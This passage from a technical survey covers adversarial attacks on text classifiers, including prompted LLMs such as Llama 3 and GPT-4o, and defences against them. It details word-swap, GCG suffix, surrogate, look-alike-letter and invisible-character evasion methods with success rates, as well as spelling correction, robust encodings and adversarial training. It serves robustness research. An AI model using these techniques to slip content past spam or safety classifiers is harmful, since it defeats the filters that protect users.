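The combined method took about a fifth to a third of the greedy search's time. But its lead is partly due to the set-up, because the classifier kept 5% dropout on while it labelled texts, which made its scores fluctuate. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a single swap could disappear in this noise, whereas the effect of five swaps was easier to detect.

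GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Andy Zou and others published in 2023 for models that generate text, also combines gradient estimates with measured losses. In each round, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist promising tokens for every position. The attacker then runs the model on a sample of these swaps, keeps the text with the best measured loss and computes a new gradient. Because the attacker chooses by measured loss, a poor gradient estimate wastes some runs but cannot make the attacker accept a bad swap.

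Gradient-guided swaps that aren't restricted to synonyms seldom produce normal sentences. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that HotFlip and GCG produced mostly nonsensical texts, while swaps proposed by a masked language model were much more readable and still succeeded.

An attack on a large model can be weak even with access to the model's gradients. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024) replaced words only with similar ones, choosing the replacement whose embedding moved furthest along the gradient. The attack succeeded on 11% to 27% of texts against Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on five classification tasks. It succeeded on 66% of film reviews against the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters. The low rates for Llama may reflect real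 robustness, or the search may have missed substitutions that would have worked.

### When the attacker sees only labels or has few queries

Greedy search needs confidence scores. If the classifier returns only a label, deleting one word usually doesn't change the output, so every word looks equally unimportant. Extreme confidence has a similar effect. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) discusses earlier work on an "illusion of robustness", in which a classifier's probabilities barely change in response to edits, so the attacker can't tell which edits to pursue even where harmful variants exist.

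A query limit also makes attacks harder, especially on long texts. When Liu and colleagues restricted earlier attacks to 100 queries per text, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 47.1% of film-review sentences but only 7.1% of full-length reviews. Ranking the words of a 215-word review takes 215 queries, so the attack would typically reach the limit before replacing anything.

Attackers can avoid both problems by searching on a model of their own, called a surrogate, and sending only the finished texts to the target. This search has no query limit and can use confidence scores. But texts that fool one model may not fool another. Jin and colleagues gave film reviews that had fooled BERT to two older kinds of network, which still labelled about 85% of them correctly.

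Liu and colleagues make success more likely by using four surrogates together. They repeat the search with different weights on the four models to produce varied altered texts. They then favour texts that the surrogates still misclassify after further small synonym changes, because a text that works only in one exact wording is less likely to transfer to an unfamiliar model. They send the ten best candidates to the target, and the attack succeeds if any of them changes the label. Against BERT, the attack succeeded within these ten queries on 99.1% of full-length film reviews and 58.8% of news texts.

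*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs even less information. The attacker has 50 texts and can obtain the target's labels for them. A clustering program sorts the texts and their labels into three broad groups, and the attacker trains a surrogate to recognise these groups. The attacker then searches for substitutions on the surrogate much as TextFooler does, but pushes each text towards the group furthest from it in meaning. After obtaining the initial 50 labels, the attacker can try each text on the target with a single query.

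### How vulnerable undefended classifiers are

In 2019, TextFooler, one of the first attacks tested on BERT, reduced BERT's accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6% on business reviews and from 97.8% to 19.3% on fake-news detection. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real. A single success rate can obscure this difference, which matters when an attacker benefits from only one kind of error, as a spammer does.

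Later models of the same type did little better. Wang and Lin used TextFooler to attack fine-tuned versions of BERT and its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa. On film-review sentences, the attack reduced the accuracy of all three from above 91% to between 6% and 9%. The result for BGE-M3, a newer model with 567 million parameters, was similar. Accuracy after the attack was higher on textual entailment with science questions, at 43% to 47% for the first three models.

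Wang and Lin left generative models out of their benchmark. In preliminary tests, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the smaller Phi-3 were less accurate than BERT even without an attack, and Wang and Lin argued that robustness figures for a poor classifier would be misleading. This objection does not apply to every task. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a prompted Llama 3 of the same size labelled 94.2% of business reviews correctly, though only 81.6% of news topics.

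The table compares results from 2025 and 2026. The BGE-M3 attack used confidence scores from the target, while the attacks on the prompted models used surrogates.

| Classifier | Task | Queries per text | Attack success rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3, fine-tuned | Film-review sentences, 2 labels | 91 on average | 93% | Wang and Lin |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted | News topics | up to 10 | 39% | Liu and colleagues |
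| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted | Business reviews | up to 10 | 65% | Liu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted | News topics | up to 10 | 42% | Liu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted | Business reviews | up to 10 | 73% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | News topics | up to 10 | 32% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | Business reviews | up to 10 | 64% | Liu and colleagues |
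| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, prompted (average) | Emotions in tweets, 6 labels | 1 | 46% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, prompted (average) | Film reviews, 5 labels | 1 | 41% | Wang and colleagues |

The lower rates for the prompted models don't prove that these models are more robust, because the attackers had far fewer queries and no scores from the target. The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of attack. Against Llama 3 on business reviews, two older surrogate attacks succeeded on only 9% and 12% of texts, while the newer one succeeded on 65%, so testing with the older attacks alone would have made the model seem fairly safe.

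Wang and colleagues also found that sending five candidates per text instead of one raised the success rate against the two GPT models to about 69% on both tasks. If the five attempts had been independent, each with a 46% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded about 95% of the time. The later candidates were probably weaker, and for some texts no candidate seems to work.

These figures also include some mild errors. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the model's answer at all, so moving a film review from "very positive" to "positive" counts as much as moving it to "very negative". The rates from both surrogate studies may also include cases where the substitution changed the text's correct label.

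Small random edits rarely fool an LLM classifier, so an attacker needs to search for changes that work. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on spam classification with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Unguided small edits succeeded at most 1% of the time, while guided rewriting, which can change much more than single words, succeeded 25% to 75% of the time.

The newest target in the table is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI and other developers have since released several generations of more capable models, and these results do not show how well those models resist word substitutions.

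## Character edits and the tokeniser

Most misspellings don't stop people from understanding a text. Pruthi and colleagues altered a few characters in each of 50 film reviews to fool a classifier, and human readers could still identify the sentiment of 48, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. But a typo can change the classifier's input more than a synonym does, because it alters how the tokeniser splits the text.

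### From one token to several

Most tokenisers learn their vocabulary from a large collection of text. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Most misspellings are too rare to become single tokens, so they stay in pieces. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, ran the word "doctor" and a typo through several public tokenisers:

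| Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc, tro |
| ByT5 (byte-level) | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

With GPT-4o's tokeniser, "The doctor was kind" has four tokens. A typo that splits "doctor" into two tokens makes it five and moves "was" and every token after it back by one place. The model no longer receives the embedding it learned for "doctor" and has to infer the word from two fragments that appeared mostly in other words in its training data.

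This typo takes two token edits, one replacement and one insertion, or three edits with Llama-3.2's tokeniser. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured five tokeniser families and found that one random character edit changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changes only 1.0 to 1.7.

In tests, nine sentence-embedding models kept 51% to 63% of their score on a sentence-similarity task after 10% of the characters were randomly replaced, and 87% to 89% after 10% of the words were deleted. This comparison exaggerates the harm of a single typo, because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. When the number of changed tokens was equal, deleting words moved the embedding about three times as far as character edits did.

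Unlike random noise, an attacker can choose the most harmful typo, and splitting misspelled words into fragments gives the attacker more distinct inputs to choose from. A classifier with a vocabulary of whole words replaces every unknown spelling with the same "unknown" token, so most misspellings of "beautiful" give it the same input. BERT receives different fragments for almost every misspelling. In the tests by Pruthi and colleagues, BERT was more accurate than a whole-word network on clean text, but the one-character attack cut BERT's accuracy to 45.8% and the whole-word network's from 79.2% to 58.6%.

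Large models can often read fragmented text. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models correctly spelled maths problems split into single characters. Qwen3-32B still solved 93.0% of them, down from 95.6%, whereas the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. However, these models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which a classifier with a trained head can't do. Size helped less in tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, who altered simple multiple-choice questions with typos, unusual formatting and other everyday variations. Their models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters both lost 26% of their accuracy, and one with 7 billion lost 22%.

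### Kinds of character edit

Typing errors are the most familiar character edits. People swap neighbouring letters, leave one out, add one or hit the wrong key, and scanning software makes similar mistakes, such as reading "rn" as "m". Sometimes the result is another real word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of their 14 models gave a wrong answer. Both words are single tokens, so fragmentation can't explain the wrong answers.

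Insertions and deletions can also affect spaces. Moving one space turns the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") into "güns ayısı", which multilingual BERT's tokeniser cuts into four pieces instead of two.

Look-alike letters are different characters that appear the same on screen. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have separate codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and a tokeniser reads only the codes.

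Some Unicode characters are invisible, but the tokeniser still converts them into tokens. Zhuo and colleagues inserted them into exam questions to discourage students from copying the questions into a chatbot. Inserting one after every visible character turns "the" into six tokens. This lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy on maths problems from 95.6% to 57.5%, but DeepSeek-Reasoner's only from 94.4% to 88.5%. Inserting three after every visible character lowered their accuracy to 2.2% and 70.6%, respectively. An attacker with a small edit budget could not change nearly as much of a text.

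### Edit distance

Word substitution leaves the number of positions unchanged, so two texts can be compared position by position. This comparison doesn't work for insertions and deletions, because they shift every character that follows. Deleting the "H" from "Hello" gives "ello", which differs from the original in four of five positions, although the attacker made only one edit.

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, avoids this problem by allowing the letters to shift. For two strings $S$ and $S'$, let $S_1$ be the first character of $S$ and $S_{2:}$ the rest. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise,

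$$d(S,S') = \begin{cases} d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}) & \text{if } S_1 = S'_1 \\ 1+\min\{d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}),\; d(S_{2:},S'),\; d(S,S'_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of character replacements, deletions and insertions needed to turn one into the other. Turning "Hello" into "Haloo", for example, takes two replacements, "e" with "a" and the second "l" with "o", so the distance is 2. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a classifier $k$-robust at a text if it gives the same label to every text within distance $k$ of it. A certificate for edit distance has to prove this property.

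The Charmer attack treats insertions, deletions and replacements all as replacements. It puts a placeholder before, between and after the characters, so the five letters of "Hello" become 11 positions. Replacing a letter with a placeholder deletes the letter, and replacing a placeholder with a letter inserts one. A text of 100 characters has 201 positions. Charmer tries a space at each position, keeps the 20 where this raises the loss most, and tests every character there. It makes the most harmful edit, then repeats the process. On news texts, it fooled BERT 98.5% of the time with an average of 3.7 edits. Against Llama 2-Chat on film reviews, it needed an average of about 2.5 edits. TextFooler, which swaps words, changed an average of 21 characters on the same task and succeeded less often, on 86% of texts.

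The placeholders keep characters aligned, but not tokens. The gradient estimate for a swap compares two embeddings at the same position, so it cannot be computed when one token becomes two. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, therefore considered gradient-based adversarial training against typos unworkable for BERT. Like several other researchers, they instead altered the text before it reached the classifier.

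### Unicode normalisation

Normalisation replaces certain variant characters with standard ones. One form, NFKC, turns circled, full-width and other styled letters into ordinary ones. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers. When text was styled, 13 of them lost between 51% and 61% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The other model lost only 11%. Its tokeniser, taken from the multilingual language model XGLM, applies NFKC first.

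Cleaning text before classifying it removes some of the original formatting. NFKC turns "m²" into "m2", for instance. But it leaves Latin and Cyrillic letters distinct and keeps most invisible characters, so developers need extra rules for both. An invisible character in the middle of an English word may be a good sign of spam, but a classifier that receives only the cleaned text can't use it. Developers can avoid this loss by also giving the classifier a record of what the cleaning changed.

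### Spelling correction

Pruthi and colleagues put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. For each word in the text, it predicts the correct word from the first letter, the last letter, the inner letters without their order, and the surrounding words. Swapping inner letters has no effect, because "beautiful" and "beuatiful" are the same input to the recogniser.

The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it can't identify a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, or replace the word with a neutral one such as "a". The neutral word gave the best protection overall. With it, the classifier labelled 75.0% of film reviews correctly under the worst single edit, compared with 73.0% with the second recogniser and 68.0% when unidentified words were passed on. Adversarial training without a recogniser reached only 47.0%.

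The ranking is surprising because the second recogniser got only 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the neutral word. Pruthi and colleagues explain the ranking by sensitivity, their term for the share of an attacker's variants that still reach the classifier as distinct inputs. Sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words on, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. A wrong correction does little harm if it removes an unimportant word, but every distinct output gives the attacker another chance to fool the classifier.

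On clean film reviews, the neutral word reduced accuracy from 90.3% to 88.3%. Accuracy fell more, from 89% to 84%, when the task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same, because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names. That test had only 200 examples, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but names often matter in such a task.

### One code for many spellings

Jones and colleagues wanted only for a word and its typos to reach the classifier in the same form, whereas a spelling corrector tries to recover the original word. They sorted the 100,000 most frequent English words into groups and replaced each word with the most common member of its group. They matched each typo to the most frequent word it could come from, then replaced it in the same way. A string that matches no word or listed typo becomes a mask token, which BERT treats as a missing word.

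The difficulty is that different words share typos. "Aut" could come from "at" or "aunt". If all words that share a typo belong to the same group, no typo can change the code, but chains of shared typos then join words as different as "at" and "about". If every word has its own group, the classifier keeps all the distinctions and the attacker keeps most of the options. To balance the two, Jones and colleagues looked for a grouping $C$ with a high value of

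$$\Phi(C) = -\gamma \sum_i \rho_i \lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2 \;-\; (1-\gamma)\sum_i \rho_i\, |B_i|$$

$\rho_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $v_i$ is a vector with a 1 in that word's position and zeros elsewhere. $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's group. $|B_i|$ is the number of different codes that the word and its typos can receive. The first sum measures how much the grouping obscures differences between words, the second measures how many options it leaves the attacker, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

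In a vocabulary of two equally common words, merging them makes the first sum 0.5. If one is nine times as common as the other, the sum is only 0.18. The method therefore tends to merge rare words with common ones, since a classifier that confuses them will seldom be wrong.

The attacker in this study could make one typo inside every word. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under this rule, and an average film review about 10^97. For 66% of the film reviews, however, all the variants received the same encoding, so a single run of the classifier checked them all. The table gives the average accuracy on six classification tasks:

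| System | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT, also trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The last figure covers every allowed variant. The others come from a limited search, so the true values may be lower. But robust encodings reduce accuracy on clean text by ten points, and by more where exact wording matters, as on one entailment task where accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%.

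### Models that read bytes or characters

A byte-level model receives the text's raw bytes, so the input loses no information. ByT5 has a vocabulary of only 259 tokens, and "doctro" has the same six tokens as "doctor", with the last two swapped. Tao and colleagues trained a character-level model, CANINE, and three models with ordinary tokenisers in the same way. When 10% of the characters were randomly replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on the sentence-similarity task, while the others kept 49% to 55%.

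Other results are less favourable. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the model with ByT5's tokeniser lost 14% of its accuracy when English text contained typos and similar noise, close to the average loss of 15% for all 14 models. Random noise is also a weaker test than an edit chosen to cause an error. Pruthi and colleagues found that the worst single edit cut the accuracy of a small character-level network from 70.3% to 32.6%, because this kind of network, like BERT, receives a different input for every misspelling. The network is much older and smaller than current byte-level models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that resists noise will also resist attack.

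Byte-level models also need longer inputs. Gemma-2's tokens averaged about 4.7 bytes in the training data of Altıntaş and colleagues, so the same text is nearly five times as long for ByT5. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte-level models consistently struggle to match the training efficiency and performance of models with ordinary tokenisers.

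*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a newer design that groups bytes into longer patches to reduce computation. It reports 99.9% accuracy on two spelling tasks, but these tasks don't test whether a classifier keeps the right label under attack. Developers can also keep an ordinary tokeniser but vary its splits at random, so that the model receives familiar words in unfamiliar pieces. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) argues for this approach.

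### Edits and texts that the rules do not cover

The tests of spelling correction and robust encodings restricted the attacker to the inside of words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues repeated them on film reviews with BERT and lifted the restrictions one at a time. The table gives the attack success rates:

| What the attacker may do | Against spelling correction | Against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
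| Edit inner lowercase letters, once per word, in words of four letters or more | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Also edit shorter words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Also edit a word more than once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Also change a word's last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Also change a word's first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Also use characters other than lowercase letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All of these | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee of Jones and colleagues covers only the edits they listed, so these results don't contradict it, but they do show that a small change is enough to fall outside the list. An unlisted edit can turn the word that carries the sentiment into a mask token, which hides it from the classifier. Some of the successful attacks may be unfair tests of the defences, because changing a first letter can produce a different word, and the readers in the study by Pruthi and colleagues saw only edits to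 inner letters.

More rules would stop more attacks, but they would also damage more legitimate text. Replacing every "ş" with "s" would make Turkish spelling more consistent, since Turkish speakers with an English keyboard often type "s" for "ş", but it would also merge "şık" ("stylish") with "sık" ("frequent"). Deleting invisible characters would damage standard Persian spelling, which uses one to separate parts of some words, and converting Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters would corrupt Russian. Robust encodings built from English words would turn much of a Turkish message into mask tokens. In program code, a spelling corrector may treat a variable name such as "usr_cnt" as a mistake. Developers can limit the damage by detecting the language first or by converting look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, though short messages and brand names will still cause errors.

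Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising than spelling correction. When they trained BERT on one-character attacks, the success rate of such attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, and accuracy on clean text fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. Word substitutions still succeeded 95% of the time. Training on word substitutions did not make the classifier less vulnerable to character edits, which succeeded 67.3% of the time.

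## How adversarial training on text works and what it costs

Training BERT on one-character attacks made it much harder to fool with such attacks. To get this protection, a developer has to attack the classifier repeatedly during training, and each attack requires running the classifier many times. The inner maximum in the min-max formula represents this search for attacks, which takes up most of the computation.

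### One round of training

Developers usually begin with a classifier that they have already fine-tuned on clean texts, meaning texts that nobody has attacked. They then repeat these steps:

1. Pick some training texts and attack them, using the classifier's current weights.
2. Give each attacked text the correct label of its original.
3. Mix the attacked texts with clean ones.
4. Update the weights on this mixture and return to the first step.

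Suppose the attack replaces "perfect" with "spotless" in the film review from earlier. The new text keeps the label "positive", so its loss is large. If the mixture has $m$ texts, with clean texts $C$ and attacked texts $A$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{m}\left(\sum_{i \in C} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{j \in A} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x'_j, y_j)\right)$$

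Here $x'_j$ is the variant that the attack found, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ is the step size. The attack changes the text to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed, and the update then changes the weights to lower the loss on that text.

The update also changes which variants fool the classifier. "Spotless" may now be safe while "flawless" causes an error, so the developer has to search again. The second step assumes that the edit preserved the correct label. Training includes clean texts because most texts the classifier will later receive are ordinary.

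### Attacking once or in every round

The simplest version, adversarial data augmentation, goes through these steps only once. The developer attacks a trained classifier, adds the attacked texts to the training data and trains again. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 19.1% to 38.6% on news topics and from 10.3% to 19.0% on full-length film reviews. The developer has to know the attack in advance to make the examples.

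Adding more examples of this kind helps less and less. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) added between one and four attacked variants of each film-review sentence to the training data. BERT's robustness improved as the data grew, but the gains levelled off when the set reached four to five times its original size. A likely reason is that a fixed set reflects the weaknesses of an earlier model. Once the classifier has learned the examples, their loss is close to zero and further training on them changes it little, even if other variants still fool it.

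In each round, Howe and colleagues attack 200 texts using the model's current weights and add the results to a pool that keeps the examples from earlier rounds. They then train on 1,000 texts, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest from a set of 20,000 clean texts. The first round therefore uses 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones, and every round from the fourth on uses 800 attacked texts and 200 clean ones.

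After that, the pool holds more texts than a round can use. Howe and colleagues rank the attacked texts once by loss and once by how recent they are, average the two ranks to get $r_i$, and draw texts with weights proportional to $e^{0.005\, r_i}$. A text 140 places higher in the ranking has about twice the weight, and one 1,000 places higher has about 150 times as much. Older texts can still be drawn, but the classifier trains mostly on recent ones that it gets wrong.

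### Why the search costs more than the update

The cost of a round follows from two approximations that Howe and colleagues use. Running a model with $P$ parameters on one token takes about $2P$ arithmetic operations. Computing the gradient afterwards takes another $4P$. If all texts have $T$ tokens, an update on 1,000 texts costs

$$C_{\text{update}} \approx 1{,}000 \times 6PT$$

The inner attack is GCG, which here adds ten tokens to the end of a text and improves them step by step. Each step needs one gradient, at a cost of $6PT$, and then a run of the classifier on each of 128 candidate texts, at $2PT$ each. For 200 texts and $k$ steps, the search costs

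$$C_{\text{search}} \approx 200 \times k \times (6 + 128 \times 2)\,PT$$

The search takes about $8.7k$ times as much compute as the update, regardless of model size or text length. The number of steps, $k$, rises from 8 to 64 over the course of training, because a weak attack seldom succeeds once the model is more robust. With 64 steps, the classifier scores over 1.6 million candidates to produce 200 training examples.

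| Steps per text | Candidates scored in one round | Search cost divided by update cost | The same ratio if the model reuses earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 204,800 | 70 | 4 |
| 36 | 921,600 | 314 | 17 |
| 64 | 1,638,400 | 559 | 31 |

The last column accounts for the computation saved when the attacker changes only the end of a text. The models in this study read from left to right, so they can store their results for the unchanged beginning and process only the ten new tokens of each candidate. The column assumes texts of 300 tokens and a gradient over the whole text. Howe and colleagues report that the attack required much more computation when they placed the added tokens at the start of the text, where stored results can't be reused.

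Word swaps can occur anywhere in a text, so they allow less reuse of computation between queries. BERT allows none, because each token's vector depends on the tokens on both sides. A training update on one text takes about as much compute as three queries. TextFooler averages 166 queries for a film-review sentence, which take about 55 times as much compute as the update. For fake-news articles, it averages 4,403 queries, which take almost 1,500 times as much.

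### Cheaper searches

Because repeated attacks take so much computation, most early work on text attacked the classifier once and retrained it. In 2021, two groups reduced the computation needed for repeated attacks on real words. Jin Yong Yoo and Yanjun Qi designed an attack for training called A2T, which ranks words by their gradients instead of deleting them one at a time. For a 215-word review, this replaces 215 queries with a single forward and backward pass, which takes about as much computation as three queries. A2T also uses a smaller sentence encoder to check similarity of meaning. Yoo and Qi reported that the trained models better resisted both A2T and other word-substitution attacks.

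Maor Ivgi and Jonathan Berant compared searching for adversarial examples once with searching at every training step. They also tried making random allowed substitutions at every step, without any search. This worked better than the usual method of adding examples found by a single search, and training was about ten times as fast. Searching at every step took more computation but made the models even more robust. Generating new examples throughout training can therefore matter more than making each one as harmful as possible.

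Other developers avoid the search through real words by perturbing the embeddings during training, which takes only a few gradient steps per text.

### How robustness changes with model size

Howe and colleagues measured what adversarial training achieves as models grow. They attacked Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with about 0.5 to 14 billion. They then adversarially trained all the Pythia sizes, but only the Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The classifiers had six tasks:

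- recognising spam emails
- judging whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers
- choosing the less harmful of two chatbot answers
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

The attacks in this study add tokens to a text without changing the original words. The added tokens are mostly gibberish that a human reader would notice, but they rarely change the correct label. The design of the password and word-length tasks guarantees this, and Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand for the other tasks. The results are strong evidence about how adversarial training scales, but weaker evidence about synonym swaps, which alter the words that carry the meaning.

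Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to compare word lengths. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones seemed more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

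Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, or after 1,000 new attacked examples. With further rounds, it fell below 5% for models of all sizes. The protection also held against GCG with 128 steps, twice as many as the strongest attack in training, but it did not hold reliably when the attacker put the tokens at the start of the text.

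Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same level of robustness. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each round takes about 1,500 times as much compute if the number of search steps is the same. To match the smallest model's total compute, it would have to reach the same robustness in 1,500 times fewer rounds. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which is only 12 times fewer.

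A larger model can still be the better choice if attacked examples are scarce, for instance because people have to check that each one kept its label. Larger models did not improve faster than smaller ones, but those that started out more robust kept their lead through training.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

An attacker can also spend more compute. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate rises smoothly with the number of search steps, both before and after adversarial training. They describe the relationship as

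$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b \kappa^a$$

where $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the compute spent on the attack, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between models and tasks. The left side is the odds of success. If $a$ were 1, each doubling of compute would double the odds, and the success rate would rise from 2% to 3.9% and then to 7.5%. This curve has no level of compute beyond which further searching is useless.

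Adversarial training makes attacks succeed less often for the same amount of attacker compute. Attacks on the Pythia spam classifiers that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on each email succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it. The adversarial training used 0.001% of the pretraining compute. Pythia was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, so this is equivalent to ordinary training on about 3 million more.

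To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a graph means that

$$A = cD^s$$

where $D$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, $A$ is the compute the attacker needs per text, $s$ is the slope of the line and $c$ is a constant. If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker's requirement grows by a factor of $2^s$. With a slope of 1, it would also double, and the success rate would stay at 2% if both sides doubled their spending.

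The slopes were below 1 for every model in the comparison. For example, at a slope of 0.5, if the defender doubles the training compute, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much compute to maintain a 2% success rate. An attacker who also doubles their compute therefore succeeds more often. To make the attacker need ten times as much compute, the defender would have to use 100 times as much.

With the same amount of adversarial training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. But the trend is based on models with at most 11.6 billion parameters, and part of the increase arises because each run of a larger model uses more compute. The defender also needs that extra compute for every ordinary text the classifier labels.

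The slope also doesn't show how often each side has to repeat its work. The defender trains once to protect the classifier on all texts, whereas the attacker in this comparison has to start again for each text. The defender can therefore be better off overall even when the graph shows the attacker's position improving. A spammer who can reuse one successful message thousands of times removes some of the defender's advantage.

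### How adversarial training compares with other defences

Separate studies of defences are hard to compare because each one uses its own attacks and limits. Li and colleagues therefore tested ten existing defences and a new one on BERT under the same conditions. An attacker could choose from up to 50 synonyms per word and change at most 30% of the words in a news text or 10% in a film review. The defences could not use the attacker's synonym list. The table shows part of the results, with accuracy under attack measured on 1,000 texts per task:

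| Defence | News, clean | News, under TextFooler | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Attacked texts added once | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| PGD (perturbs embeddings) | 94.7% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB (perturbs embeddings) | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ (allows larger perturbations) | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
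| ASCC (mixes the embeddings of synonyms) | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |

FreeLB++, the new method, did best against TextFooler, but the classifier trained with it still got about half the texts wrong. ASCC was at a disadvantage because its synonym list differed from the attacker's. When Li and colleagues gave it the same list, its accuracy on attacked news texts rose from 28.2% to 39.0%.

The later benchmark by Wang and Lin is much less favourable to training on embeddings. They used the default settings of the attacks and tested every text in each test set. These are their results for RoBERTa on film-review sentences:

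| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Training time compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT (perturbs embeddings token by token) | 95.2% | 9.2% | 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | 94.3% | 11.6% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 94.5% | 23.5% | 1.2 |
| Temperature scaling, fixed | 94.7% | 45.6% | 1.1 |
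| Temperature scaling, adjusted for each text | 94.8% | 48.9% | 1.1 |

PGD takes five gradient steps to find a harmful perturbation and one more to update the weights. This is roughly six times the work of ordinary training, and the training time increases by about as much.

The two benchmarks probably disagree partly because they limit the attacker differently. Li and colleagues set their limits because they considered attacks that can change almost every word too hard for any defence to resist. A method that helps against an attacker allowed only a few edits may make no difference against one allowed many. The second benchmark also leaves out training on attacked texts, so the poor results for PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT do not show that the full loop with real word substitutions would fail.

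Results for a larger model are just as uneven. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FreeLB to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Its accuracy at checking factual claims was 76% on clean texts and 67% under attack. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, its accuracy was 74% on clean texts but only 22% under attack, compared with 48% under attack for the undefended model.

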